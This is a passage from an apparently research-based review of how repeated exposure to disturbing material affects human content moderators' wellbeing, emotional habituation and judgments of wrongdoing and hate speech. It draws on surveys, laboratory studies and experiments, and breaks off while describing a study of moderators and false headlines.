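Gauthier and colleagues attribute the weak result for hours mainly to how little the hours varied among their moderators. Most reported about four hours a day or less, perhaps because employers cap the time. The most common answer was two hours in the international sample and three in Seattle.

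A narrow range of exposure makes an estimate imprecise but does not show that the effect is small. If 0.27 points per hour held across a full working day, a moderator with eight hours of distressing content would score 1.6 points higher on depression than one with two hours. At the upper end of the interval, the difference would be 3.9 points, which is large against a cut-off of 10. The Seattle analysis had a wider range because it also included labelers and support workers, who spent far less time on such content, but with only 45 people its estimate was still imprecise.

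The surveys also differ in which levels of exposure they compared. Spence and DeMarco compared daily with occasional exposure, while Gauthier and colleagues mostly compared lighter and heavier daily exposure. Someone who spends two hours on distressing content every working day would probably be in Spence and DeMarco's daily group, as would most of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study. Harm could rise sharply once exposure becomes daily and then level off, which would explain both results. No survey has measured both frequency and hours in enough people to test this.

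The wording of the question may matter too. Spence and DeMarco describe their results in terms of exposure to content that moderators "found to be distressing". If two moderators had identical queues, the one who is more easily upset could report more exposure and would probably also score higher on a distress questionnaire. Some of the link between reported exposure and distress could therefore come from temperament or current mood.

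The online survey partly avoided this problem by defining distressing as "something the average person might find upsetting". It still found a link, though a somewhat smaller one. But respondents had to judge what would upset an average person, and years of moderation could change that judgment. A moderator who has come to see beatings as mild might report little exposure after watching hundreds of them. Self-reported exposure is a poor measure for testing whether judgments shift, because a shift would also change the reports.

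### Frequency, hours, severity and years

A moderator who has reviewed violent videos one day a week for five years has had about 250 days of exposure, while one who has reviewed them every working day for three months has had about 60. The newcomer would rank higher on a question about frequency, and the veteran would rank higher on a question about years. If both spend four hours on the videos on a typical day of reviewing them, they may give the same answer to a question about hours per day.

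None of these measures captures how severe the content is. Three hours of ordinary pornography and three hours of child abuse videos count the same in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis. Research on news audiences suggests this is a serious omission. In *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) review their surveys of Americans after terrorist attacks and mass shootings. After the Boston Marathon bombing, people who had more frequently seen bloody images had more trauma symptoms and poorer functioning six months later, even after adjustment for how much coverage they had followed.

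In *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, an Israeli survey after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the odds of PTSD were 10% higher for each step up in time spent on the news and 26% higher for each step up in the number of gory videos watched. The steps are in different units, so the percentages don't show whether amount or content matters more.

Unlike moderators, news audiences choose what to watch. Holman and colleagues found that people who were more distressed after one tragedy tended to watch more coverage of the next, so exposure and distress can each increase the other. Among moderators, distress may instead reduce exposure, because those who are struggling can ask for a milder queue or resign.

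### Accumulation and the people who leave

All of the moderator surveys above took their main measurements at a single point in time. They have no baseline from before the job, and they can't show whether harm builds up with everything a person has seen or depends on exposure in the past few weeks and fades after the person moves to a different queue. The CORE-10 covers only the past week, so a high score may reflect either a few bad days or years of distress.

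Results are mixed on whether harm builds up with years on the job. The online survey found no link between time in the role and distress, trauma or wellbeing. Among the African moderators, those who had worked longer were not reliably more distressed, but their wellbeing was lower, by about 1.5 points for each step on a four-step scale of time worked.

These weak links could reflect survivor bias, in which the people who cope worst drop out of the sample. According to OSHwiki, moderators often cite poor mental health as a major reason for leaving. Suppose 100 people start the job with a distress score of 8. After a year, half still score 8 and half score 16, so the whole group averages 12. If 40 of the 50 who got worse have resigned, the remaining 60 average 9.3, and a staff survey would miss most of the harm.

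The higher distress among former moderators in the African survey fits this, although lasting trauma or unemployment could also explain it. Those who had left longer ago were not reliably less distressed.

Survivor bias normally makes exposure look less harmful than it is, so it probably doesn't explain the higher distress among moderators with daily exposure. It is a better explanation for the weak results on years on the job. It would also affect any comparison of experienced and new moderators' decisions. If experienced moderators remove fewer violent posts, the job may have changed them, or the colleagues who found violence hardest to bear may have left.

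### Following moderators at TaskUs

The best way to separate these possibilities is to follow the same people over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. All of them worked mainly with highly graphic or otherwise egregious material, and the company offered them resilience training during paid time.

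The team surveyed staff every six months between May 2022 and November 2023 and grouped the answers by how long each person had worked there: up to 3 months, 5 to 10 months, or 11 to 16 months. The study therefore follows people only into roughly their second year. A standard questionnaire for people in helping jobs measured secondary traumatic stress, burnout and compassion satisfaction (the satisfaction people get from helping others), and another measured resilience.

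Only 131 people completed a survey in the third period. The table gives their average scores. The last column gives the average scores of the other 180 people in the second period, calculated from the paper's published averages.

| Measure (possible scores) | 0–3 months | 5–10 months | 11–16 months | Other 180 people, 5–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
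| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 19.4 |
| Compassion satisfaction (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 43.0 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 34.6 |

Burnout, compassion satisfaction and resilience all worsened slightly between the first and third periods, and these changes were statistically significant. Secondary traumatic stress rose by one point, which was not statistically significant, although the data would also fit a rise of more than two and a half points. Average burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed in the questionnaire's low range.

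The team also measured perceived stress and found no reliable change when comparing scores from the same people. The average rose from 12.0 to 15.1, from the low range to the moderate one, but those averages come from different people. The team added the stress scale later, so nobody had scores for both the first and third periods.

Drop-out may have made the results look better than they were. The 180 people without a third survey were already doing worse in the second period than those who completed one, most clearly on burnout. Some had joined too late to take it, and others may have left the company or declined to answer, but Savio and colleagues could not tell which. Everyone in the sample had also completed a survey in the second period, so the study excludes anyone who quit in the first few months.

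The study had no control group, because the team considered it unethical to withhold support from people at risk. TaskUs also screens applicants with a test meant partly to identify those likely to cope with the work. The modest changes could reflect the training, the screening, the loss of people who were struggling, or a job that does little harm to most people in its first year or so. The study also did not compare moderators by hours of exposure or severity of content, so it can't show whether more exposure does more harm. One reason for not making this comparison was that the queues for the worst content contained harmless items and the milder queues contained some severe ones.

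All the researchers worked for TaskUs, which has a commercial interest in showing that moderators can do this work safely. They did not run the training or manage the moderators, and they promised confidentiality, but some staff may still have hesitated to tell their employer that they were unwell. TaskUs announced the results as "proving" that such programs reduce the work's impact on moderators' health, but the researchers wrote that they could not draw definitive causal conclusions about the program because the study had no control group.

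## Do reactions to disturbing material weaken or strengthen over time?

Reactions can weaken and strengthen at the same time, sometimes in the same person. Moderators who review child sexual abuse material describe shutting down emotionally within their first few months, but for some the images also come back during sex or around children. Laboratory research has found a milder version of this split. When people see the same unpleasant picture repeatedly, their sweating and heart-rate reactions soon fade, but a sudden noise still startles them more while they look at it. All of this evidence concerns feelings and bodily reactions, so it doesn't show whether people who have got used to disturbing material label it differently.

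### Two processes at once

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. Sensitization is the strengthening of a response, as when someone recently bitten by a dog jumps at every bark. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repeated stimulation can cause both. The two processes develop independently in the nervous system and combine to produce the observed reaction, so an unchanged reaction could mean that neither process occurred or that they cancelled out.

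In this dual-process theory, habituation occurs in the pathway that links a particular stimulus to a particular response. Sensitization occurs in what *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* calls a "state system", which sets a person's general level of arousal. Habituation should therefore be mostly limited to the familiar stimulus, while sensitization can strengthen reactions to new stimuli.

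A person could become calmer at work and jumpier at home if repeated exposure dulls reactions to familiar material but raises general arousal. As an invented example, suppose a moderator's reaction to a first beating video is 10 on some scale. After a week of similar videos, habituation has cut it to 5, but higher arousal adds 3 to every reaction. Beatings now score 8, so the moderator seems to be getting used to the job. But a first suicide video now scores 13 instead of the 10 it would have scored a week earlier, and a slammed door goes from 1 to 4. In practice, the two processes need not simply add up.

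The theory predicts that a queue of mild, repetitive material will mostly produce habituation. Novel and especially intense stimuli set off both habituation and sensitization, according to *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, so reactions to severe material may grow before they shrink. Sensitization tends to dominate early in a session and habituation later, as *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* describes. Varied material should slow habituation because the reaction to each new kind of item starts close to full strength.

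Unpredictability should matter too. The Soviet physiologist Evgeny Sokolov argued that the brain keeps a model of its surroundings and reacts when something doesn't match it, as *The mechanism of dishabituation* explains. Spence, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, note that some moderators' queues contain a steady supply of one kind of harmful content, while others mix harmless and disturbing items without warning. Moderators might get used to a steady queue faster, even though it contains more harmful content.

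However, the dual-process theory doesn't specify how severe material must be before sensitization outweighs habituation. It can explain a weaker, stronger or unchanged reaction after the fact, so it is more useful for designing studies than for predicting how a particular moderator's reactions will change.

### The same picture, hundreds of times

In a typical experiment, volunteers look at photographs of mutilated bodies or attacks, mixed with erotic pictures and neutral ones of people in everyday situations. Researchers show the same few pictures repeatedly and record bodily reactions. One is the startle blink, a reflex to a sudden stimulus such as a burst of noise. People blink harder when they are looking at something unpleasant. Another is the late positive potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity that begins about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears and is larger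 for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones.

Volunteers' reactions may fade only because they are bored. The difference between their reactions to unpleasant and neutral pictures is more informative, because boredom should affect both.

| Measure | Overall reaction as pictures repeat | Gap between unpleasant and neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance (sweating) and heart rate | Falls quickly | Disappears quickly |
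| Activity of the frowning muscle | Falls | Disappears |
| Startle blink | Falls | Persists |
| Late positive potential | Usually falls when repetitions are close together | Persists, but shrinks in some experiments |
| Response time on another task | Gets faster | Disappears almost at once |

Bradley and colleagues (1993), in *Emotion, Novelty, and the Startle Reflex*, found that every bodily reaction they measured weakened with repetition, but the startle blink alone continued to differ between unpleasant pictures and neutral or pleasant ones. Codispoti, Ferrari and Bradley (2006), in *Repetitive picture processing*, showed pictures up to 60 times each. Skin conductance and heart-rate reactions faded rapidly, while the late positive potential, a brain response, remained larger for emotional pictures to the end. A review by Ferrari, Codispoti and Bradley (2017), *Repetition and ERPs during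 emotional scene processing*, reports that unpleasant pictures still produced extra startle even after 30 consecutive showings. A person can therefore still react defensively on one measure after the reaction on another has faded.

Mastria, Ferrari and Codispoti (2017), in *Emotional Picture Perception*, tested whether habituation carries over to new pictures. They showed 33 students six photographs of people 50 times each, mixed with pictures of vehicles that never repeated. The students saw blocks of new pictures before and after. In one of two sessions, they pressed a key to indicate whether each picture showed a vehicle. New unpleasant pictures slowed their responses at first, but this effect had disappeared by the first block of repeated pictures, in which each appeared ten times. The delay returned in full when the students saw new unpleasant pictures at the end. They had got used to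 the repeated pictures but not to unpleasant pictures in general.

The brain response is harder to interpret. The gap between emotional and neutral pictures shrank but was still clear after 50 repetitions, and the team reports that the response to new pictures at the end was as large as at the start. But in the published averages, the gap between unpleasant and neutral pictures was about 2.1 microvolts at the start, 1.4 in the last ten repetitions and 1.3 for the new pictures. The gap for pleasant pictures returned almost to its starting level with the new pictures, at about 2.5. The team reports no separate test of this difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and the averages are noisy, so it is at most a hint that getting used to one picture of a mutilated body carries over to another.

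Schupp, Flösch and Flaisch (2024), in *A case-by-case analysis of EPN and LPP components*, used far more repetition. They showed 16 students a single mutilation picture 800 times, alternating with one erotic and one neutral picture, and the extra brain response did not decline. The students' ratings of how unpleasant and arousing they found the pictures also did not change reliably from before to after. But a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest change, and at 118 milliseconds per showing, the students saw the mutilation picture for only about a minute and a half in total.

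The effect of repetition also depends on spacing. Ferrari and colleagues describe experiments in which immediate repetitions weakened the late positive potential but repetitions about 90 pictures apart strengthened it, even the second time a picture appeared, probably because viewers spontaneously remembered having seen it. Neutral pictures had the same effect, so the increase isn't a sign of distress. A moderator who sees the same viral video three times in a day might show a stronger brain response without being more upset by it.

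Reactions sometimes do strengthen in laboratory studies too. Mavratzakis, Walla and Molloy (2013), in *Modulation of the Startle Reflex during Brief and Sustained Exposure*, cite cases in which the startle reflex grew during a sustained run of unpleasant pictures. Such a run is closer to a moderator's queue of abuse or violence than a mix of unpleasant, pleasant and neutral pictures is.

There is less evidence on how a break affects these reactions. Habituation often wears off once the stimulus stops, but some of it can last more than a day. Schupp and colleagues cite an experiment that spread repetitions of the same six pictures over two sessions, 80 in each, and still found a larger brain response to the emotional ones. *The dynamic features of long-term habituation of negative emotions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes systematic research on long-term habituation to negative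 material as limited. These experiments cannot show whether a moderator's reactions return after a weekend or a month away.

A more basic difference is that volunteers in these experiments see a few still pictures many times, while moderators see a stream of mostly new items, often with movement and sound. The closest match to moderation is the block of new pictures at the end of Mastria and colleagues' sessions, when reactions largely returned. If people habituated only to pictures they had already seen, moderators would hardly get used to the job, yet many say they do. Months of exposure may produce broader habituation than an hour in a laboratory. Moderators may also learn to suppress their feelings, or those who never adjust may leave.

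### What moderators describe

For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 full-time moderators from eight countries who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Moderators were commonly shocked at first and then shut down emotionally, a change that seemed to develop over the first few months. One moderator said of colleagues that "it's like they transform into robots". Many tried not to think of the victims as people or to imagine what had happened to them before and after the recording. Another moderator treated the material like a television series to analyse.

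At its most extreme, moderators' adjustment to disturbing material became desensitization, a weakening of the emotional reaction after repeated exposure. A couple of moderators wondered whether being able to do the work meant that something was wrong with them. But one person who had adjusted to other material still could not bear videos of sex with animals, because they had a dog. Some moderators found text more disturbing than images.

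The same group also reported reactions that had grown stronger or appeared for the first time. Intrusions were particularly common during sex with a partner, and some moderators had to stop or distract themselves. Being around children also triggered intrusions, and a couple of moderators began to avoid children. Others became more protective and warned relatives to watch their children more closely. A couple of women had grown suspicious that men in general might be watching or committing abuse.

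The moderator who compared the work to a television series said that keeping this distance had worked so far. But the same person reported taking sick leave for exhaustion after starting the job, and said that joy had gone out of life and the world had become "a little bit less colourful". An employer who asked only whether the material was still upsetting would have missed these effects.

The dual-process theory fits these accounts reasonably well. Reactions to familiar items in the queue fade, while general vigilance rises and extends to related things outside the queue. But general arousal does not by itself explain intrusions, which depend on particular memories, or a darker view of men, which is a belief about the world.

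Vigilance can also follow exposure to material that contains no images of violence. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues cite an earlier interview with a hate speech moderator who, on seeing a white man with a tattoo, would immediately scan his body for hate symbols. The moderator described feeling self-hatred for doing this. The same habit might affect decisions about ambiguous symbols in posts, but the interview didn't test that.

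These interviews show that detachment and distress can occur together, but not how often they do or which develops first. The team interviewed each moderator once and did not record how long they had been in the job. People who cannot detach may also leave early, which would make detachment seem a more common result of the work than it is.

In *Content Moderator Startle Response*, Bharucha, Steiger and colleagues (2022) looked more directly at the first months, studying 78 moderators with no more than six months in the job, 38 at TaskUs in the Philippines and 40 at Sutherland Global Services in Estonia. Transparency, understanding and preparedness came up as themes at both companies, from recruitment through training to the work itself. The team linked these factors to how strongly moderators startled at disturbing content and how well they got used to it.

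This makes sense if surprise keeps reactions strong, because a person who knows what the job involves has less to be surprised by. However, the study was qualitative, so "startle" here refers to moderators' experiences, not the blink reflex that Bradley and colleagues measured. The study also did not experimentally compare prepared and unprepared moderators. Because it included nobody who had been in the job for more than six months, it cannot show whether the early adjustment lasts or is followed by something worse.

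### Experienced moderators in an experiment

Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, gave the same task to people with very different amounts of moderating experience. They recruited 387 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Nearly all had moderated before, most of them part-time and commonly for five to nine hours a week. Everyone received brief training, practised on five posts and then decided which of several hundred short posts to remove (200 according to the paper's summary, 400 according to its methods section). The posts, which were either invented or adapted from real tweets, contained racism, sexism, threats and similar material.

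After every 20 posts, participants had a 30-second break. One group saw only the words "Take a break!", while the others also saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes. The pictures did not reduce stress. At the end, participants with more than two years of moderation experience reported more stress than those with two years or less (2.54 against 2.30 on a five-point scale). They also reported more distress (1.85 against 1.63) and more fatigue. The differences were small, and experience explained only 2 to 4% of the variation in each measure.

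Experienced moderators even reported more distress and fatigue after breaks with pictures than after plain ones. Less experienced moderators showed no reliable difference, so the gap between the two groups was smaller when the breaks were plain. Cook and colleagues suggest that cute or beautiful images reminded long-serving moderators of what they were trying to protect, which triggered compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from caring for others. They did not measure it, so this is speculation.

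Cook and colleagues conclude that negative feelings accumulate over a moderator's career, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They measured feelings only after the task, so the experienced moderators may have been more stressed before it began. An error in the initial survey design also prevented true random assignment to the breaks, so participants clicked one of three links instead. Researchers cannot randomly assign years of experience in any case. The online survey by Spence and colleagues (2024) found no link between distress and time in the role.

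Participants also made hundreds of decisions about whether to remove posts, but Cook and colleagues report only stress, fatigue and distress, so the experiment does not show whether decisions varied with experience. Members of the research group had voted on each post beforehand, so Cook and colleagues could have compared hit and false-alarm rates to test whether experienced moderators had a different threshold for removing posts than newer ones.

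The answers would be worth analysing, but the paper describes each screen as containing five negative posts, which suggests that few posts were harmless. If so, the data would show missed harm better than excessive removals. The reference answers were also majority votes in one research group, so experienced moderators who disagreed with them might have been applying a different platform's policy.

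Higher distress cannot replace the missing data on decisions, because feelings and judgments can change separately. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people rated hateful comments as less severe when the wording was softened, but they did not feel any better.

### Adjustment or numbness?

A fading reaction is often healthy. *Human cold habituation*, a review of how people get used to cold, describes habituation to repeated stress as a way to save energy while staying responsive to unfamiliar events. A moderator who no longer feels sick at every image may sleep better and think more clearly. Some police research is consistent with this. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues cite a survey in which officers who investigated online child exploitation reported higher wellbeing than a general sample of adults, although other studies of such officers found more secondary traumatic stress.

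Emotional numbing is a symptom of PTSD that can leave people feeling cut off from others and unable to feel happiness or love. When Spence, Bifulco and colleagues sorted the moderators' accounts by type of PTSD symptom, they grouped desensitization with cynicism, anger and fatigue. They did not diagnose anyone, so this grouping is an interpretation. A moderator who says "I feel nothing when I look at it" could be describing a useful way of adapting to the work or a sign of psychological harm.

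The best clue to whether moderators have habituated or become numb is probably how widely their reactions have dulled. With ordinary habituation, a moderator should react less to familiar material at work but still enjoy an evening with friends and be shocked by an unfamiliar kind of cruelty. With numbing, pleasure fades as well, as it apparently did for the moderator whose world had become less colourful. Researchers could test this by measuring brain responses to the standard laboratory pictures. A weak response to violent pictures and a normal response to pleasant ones would suggest habituation, while weak responses to both would suggest numbing. Intrusions, nightmares and avoidance would also be evidence of numbing, because ordinary habituation should not cause them.

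Some moderators may be suppressing what they feel rather than becoming less or more sensitive to the material. In several accounts, abuse reviewers describe deliberately trying to stay analytical, and Spence, Bifulco and colleagues warn that suppressing emotion may harm people's wellbeing and relationships in the long run. Moderators who suppress their feelings could give calm answers on a questionnaire while their bodies still react. A study would therefore need several measures, including the startle blink, because skin conductance and heart rate can settle while a defensive reaction continues.

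Researchers could also test moderators before their first shift, during the work, and some weeks after they change queues or leave. Reactions that return after time away would suggest habituation, while lasting emotional flatness towards everything would be more worrying. To show whether these changes affect moderation, the same people would also have to label matched items at each stage.

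## Does repeated exposure make wrongdoing and violence seem less serious?

People judge a wrongdoing as slightly less serious after reading the same description of it several times. The effect of seeing many different items of one kind, as moderators do, is less clear. In one experiment, parents became much more lenient after watching a few violent or sexual film clips, but a similar experiment by the same research group did not find such a large change. In another experiment, people rated later hateful posts as less hateful than the first, yet became more willing to delete them. All of these studies measured judgments or attitudes, not health, and most used rating scales. The two experiments on professional moderators tested whether they believed false headlines, not how serious they found disturbing material.

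### The same wrongdoing, up to 16 times

The "moral repetition effect" is the tendency to condemn a wrongdoing less after encountering it repeatedly. Effron and Raj (2019, *Misinformation and Morality*) found that people thought it less unethical to publish or share a fake headline they had seen before. Orchinik and colleagues (2025, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*) repeated that test with a newer and larger set of false headlines and found the same effect. In seven experiments with 3,301 people, Effron (2022, *The Moral Repetition Effect*) found that participants rated business misconduct, the sharing of fake news and various everyday wrongs as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already seen an identical description.

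In the earlier laboratory experiments, only minutes passed between viewings. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether the effect persists over longer gaps. For 15 days they texted 607 people in the United States five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants replied to each text with a rating of how interesting they found it, which gave them a reason to read it. On day 16 they rated, from 0 to 100, how unethical the behaviour in 16 headlines was. Eight of the headlines were new. Participants had seen the other eight before, for a total of 2, 4, 8 or 16 viewings including the final survey.

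The repeated headlines scored 79.40 on average and the new ones 80.85, a difference of about 1.4 points. In the earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines, the difference was about 3 points. More viewings lowered the score further, but each additional one had less effect. The best-fitting curve was logarithmic, with every doubling of the number of viewings lowering the score by about 0.55 points. On this curve, a headline seen 16 times scores 2.2 points lower than a new one. If the curve continued to 1,000 viewings, far more than the team tested, the drop would be about 5.5 points.

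Participants also rated how angry each behaviour made them and how unusual it seemed. Repeated headlines made them less angry, and the less angry they were, the less unethical they judged the behaviour to be. In the team's statistical model, the loss of anger accounted for about 1 of the 1.4 points, and the behaviour seeming less unusual accounted for another quarter of a point. The team suggests that repetition dulls emotion and that people rely partly on emotion to judge right and wrong. But participants gave all these ratings in one survey, so they may have reported less anger because they already thought the behaviour less wrong.

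Repetition also made the headlines seem truer, although every headline in the final survey was false. On a 100-point scale, belief rose from 47.3 for new headlines to 51.1 for repeated ones. This extra belief did not cancel out the drop in condemnation, even though people would presumably be angrier about wrongdoing they believed had happened.

The effect of a 1.4-point drop on moderation decisions depends on how many items score close to the threshold for removal. Suppose a moderator removes everything that scores above 50, and the items in the queue are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Lowering every score by 1.4 points would reverse 1.4% of the decisions. If half of the items scored between 45 and 55, because software had already dealt with the obvious cases, the same drop would reverse about 7%. A written rule should make the change smaller.

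The experiment applies most directly to a moderator who sees the same viral video repeatedly, and less directly to one who sees many different videos of beatings. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to occur with different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but they did not test this. Their design also could not have detected a general loss of sensitivity, because they sent every participant 75 texts about corporate wrongdoing. If those texts had made corporate wrongdoing in general seem less serious, ratings of the new headlines would have dropped too, and comparing them with ratings of the repeated headlines would not have revealed the change. To detect it, researchers would need a second group that received harmless headlines.

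Repetition may sometimes make wrongdoing seem worse. National Affairs describes a newer model, which researchers tested in five preregistered experiments with 3,939 people. In this model, repeating the same information about wrongdoing dulls emotion, but hearing about it from several sources also suggests that many people are paying attention and disapprove. The net effect depends on which process is stronger. A moderator who sees a video again because hundreds of users have complained about it might therefore judge it more harshly than one who happens to see it twice.

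### A handful of film clips

Film clips are closer to a moderator's queue because each one is different. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014) showed 1,000 American parents six short violent or sexual scenes in random order. After each scene, parents gave the minimum age at which a child should see the film. Between the first scene and the last, the average age fell from 16.9 to 13.9 years for violence and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. Because the order was random, the drop cannot be due to milder scenes coming last.

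*Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2014) reports that after a single scene, parents lowered the minimum age they considered suitable for viewing by about a year. Parents who had watched 11 or more films in the previous week changed the most, from 16.6 years to 12. Violent scenes also made parents more lenient about sex, and sexual scenes made them more lenient about violence. This effect is much broader than the habituation in laboratory studies of pictures, where reactions largely returned when people saw new unpleasant pictures.

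The change was broad, which is a reason to be cautious about what caused it. Parents answered the same question six times in about 20 minutes, and every scene contained violence or sex. Without a comparison group that watched harmless scenes, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the content. Some parents may have answered cautiously at first and relaxed as they got used to the task.

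The group did not find the same steep drop in its next experiment. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (2018), Romer, Jamieson and colleagues showed 610 parents four 90-second clips of gun violence. Half the parents saw characters with a good reason to shoot, such as self-defence, and the rest saw violence that was harder to justify. The team edited out blood and suffering to match the PG-13 rating, which warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13.

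Parents became more upset from clip to clip, whichever kind of violence they saw. They should have become less upset if repeated violence had dulled their feelings. Even so, compared with the other group, parents who watched the justified violence grew somewhat more willing to let their own child see such films. They also found the shooting more justified as they watched more of it. The effect on the minimum age was small. At the start, parents set it about ten months lower for justified violence, and the team's estimates imply that this gap widened by three or four months over the four clips. In the 2014 experiment, the minimum age had fallen by three years.

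Romer and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because parents in the later experiment were already less strict after the first clip and saw fewer clips. They also cite a study in which desensitization appeared only after four viewings of violent content. The smaller number of clips is not a convincing explanation, because in 2014 the minimum age had already dropped by a year after one clip. Removing the blood may have mattered more, but the team did not compare bloody and bloodless versions.

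The 2018 result shows that leniency need not come from weaker emotion. Parents can stay upset by a shooting and still decide that it was justified and therefore more acceptable to show. Similarly, a moderator who reviews many videos of people fighting off attackers might start leaving more of them up while finding them just as upsetting. A questionnaire about distress would not detect that change.

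The 2014 team suggested that film raters, whose job is similar to moderation, could be subject to the same effect. Dan Romer, who led both experiments, said that a rater might move a film from R to the less strict PG-13 category just by watching it a second time. Neither experiment tested professional raters. The parents were also giving a personal opinion about a short scene, so their answers are better evidence about people who judge by reaction than about people who apply a rule.

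### Hateful posts

The best-known research on desensitization to hate speech is a Polish paper, *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018). It reports two nationally representative surveys, with 1,007 and 682 respondents, and an experiment with 76 participants. In the surveys, people who encountered hate speech more often were more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. In the first survey, they also tended to find hate speech less offensive, which was linked to their greater prejudice.

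The surveys cannot establish that exposure came first. People who are already prejudiced may spend more time where others post hateful comments, and may also find those comments less offensive. This problem affects much of the field, because 25 of the 55 studies in the systematic review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* were correlational.

The Polish experiment is therefore more informative. The International Business Times reports that university students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge their design and readability, and that the researchers compared students who saw hateful comments with those who did not. The survey and experimental results both pointed to desensitization, according to *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand*, a later article on hate speech and empathy. But the experiment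 had only 76 students in two groups, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The students also read the comments in passing and did not have to decide whether each one broke a rule.

Part of the change may come from beliefs about what is normal. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed Poles twice, six months apart. Frequent users of social media saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who got their news from traditional media did. A moderator's queue gives a similarly distorted picture, since it contains far more hate than most users see. But a moderator may well believe that hateful posts are common without believing that they are acceptable.

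In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) came closer to moderation by asking 2,622 Germans and Americans to make decisions as moderators. Each participant saw eight invented social media posts. The posts ranged from "Women are just different from men" to calls for killing people. Participants rated how offensive and hateful each post was, then chose sanctions such as deleting the post or banning its sender.

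On average, participants rated the second to eighth posts as less offensive and less hateful than the first, but were more inclined to delete them. Perceived severity and the threshold for removal seem to have changed separately, so researchers would have reached opposite conclusions about whether participants had become more lenient if they had measured only perceived hatefulness or only deletions. In the same experiment, about 60% of participants found the statement "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted it deleted.

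The comparison between the first post and the later ones has weaknesses. Participants had nothing to compare the first post with, so they may have rated it high and then adjusted once they knew how extreme the others could be. The experiment also had no control group that saw harmless posts. Eight posts is a tiny fraction of what a moderator reviews in a shift, so the experiment can show how people settle into a task but not how years of moderation affect them.

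Another part of the experiment provides firmer evidence that exposure can make people stricter. Munzert and colleagues randomly chose whether participants answered questions about free speech before or after seeing the posts. Those who answered afterward were about eight percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express unpopular opinions that others find deeply offensive. They were also about four points less likely to value an internet without government censorship, although that difference came entirely from the German participants. The team had predicted lower tolerance before the study because they expected judging hateful posts to make hate speech seem a more pressing problem.

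The wording of the introduction also affected ratings. Some participants first read about plans for government regulation, while others read about civil liberties groups campaigning for free speech. Each introduction lowered perceived hatefulness by two or three points out of 100 compared with a neutral one. That is a little more than the average effect of repetition in the text-message experiment, so a change in the instructions could easily hide a small effect of exposure or be mistaken for one.

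### Insults, intolerance and threats in Austria

Whether people become more or less strict may depend on how serious the material is. Meerson, Koban and Matthes (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2025) tested this by surveying a panel of Austrians aged 16 and over in summer 2023 and again about two months later. Alina Vianne Barr, who summarised the research for the University of Vienna, describes three types of content: incivility, such as vulgar language or a harsh tone; intolerance, meaning discriminatory or exclusionary statements; and threats.

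People who encountered incivility, such as swearing, more often became less supportive of moderating it. Support for action against intolerance and threats stayed strong even among people who often saw them. For all three types, people who saw more were more likely to respond directly, such as by arguing in the comments or messaging the poster. Whether people reported a post to the platform depended more on how severe they thought the hate was. The same person could therefore become less concerned about swearing but more willing to confront someone who posted it.

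Barr writes that frequent exposure had no effect on how prevalent people thought digital hate was, but the survey questions Barr describes were about how often people encountered it and how severe they found it, so the result probably concerns perceived severity. If so, exposure changed what people wanted to do about hateful content without changing how bad they thought it was.

If moderators reacted the same way, their threshold would rise for crude insults but stay the same for threats and discrimination. An audit that combined all categories might miss this, because many correct decisions on threats would hide a change on insults. However, the survey does not show that moderators react this way, because it asked people about moderation in general and did not give them posts to judge. Users also choose where they spend time online, and those who like rough forums may both see more incivility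 and want less moderation of it. Surveying the same people twice helps establish whether the exposure or the attitude came first, but cannot rule out every such difference between them.

### False headlines and professional moderators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from parents, students and other members of the public. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) instead tested professional moderators in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe a claim more if one has encountered it before. The paper cites a report in The Verge in which former moderators said the material they reviewed had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust, or doubt that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were terrorism.

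The team recruited 199 moderators at TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines, who took part during their shifts. All had worked there for at least three months. They first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the original 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

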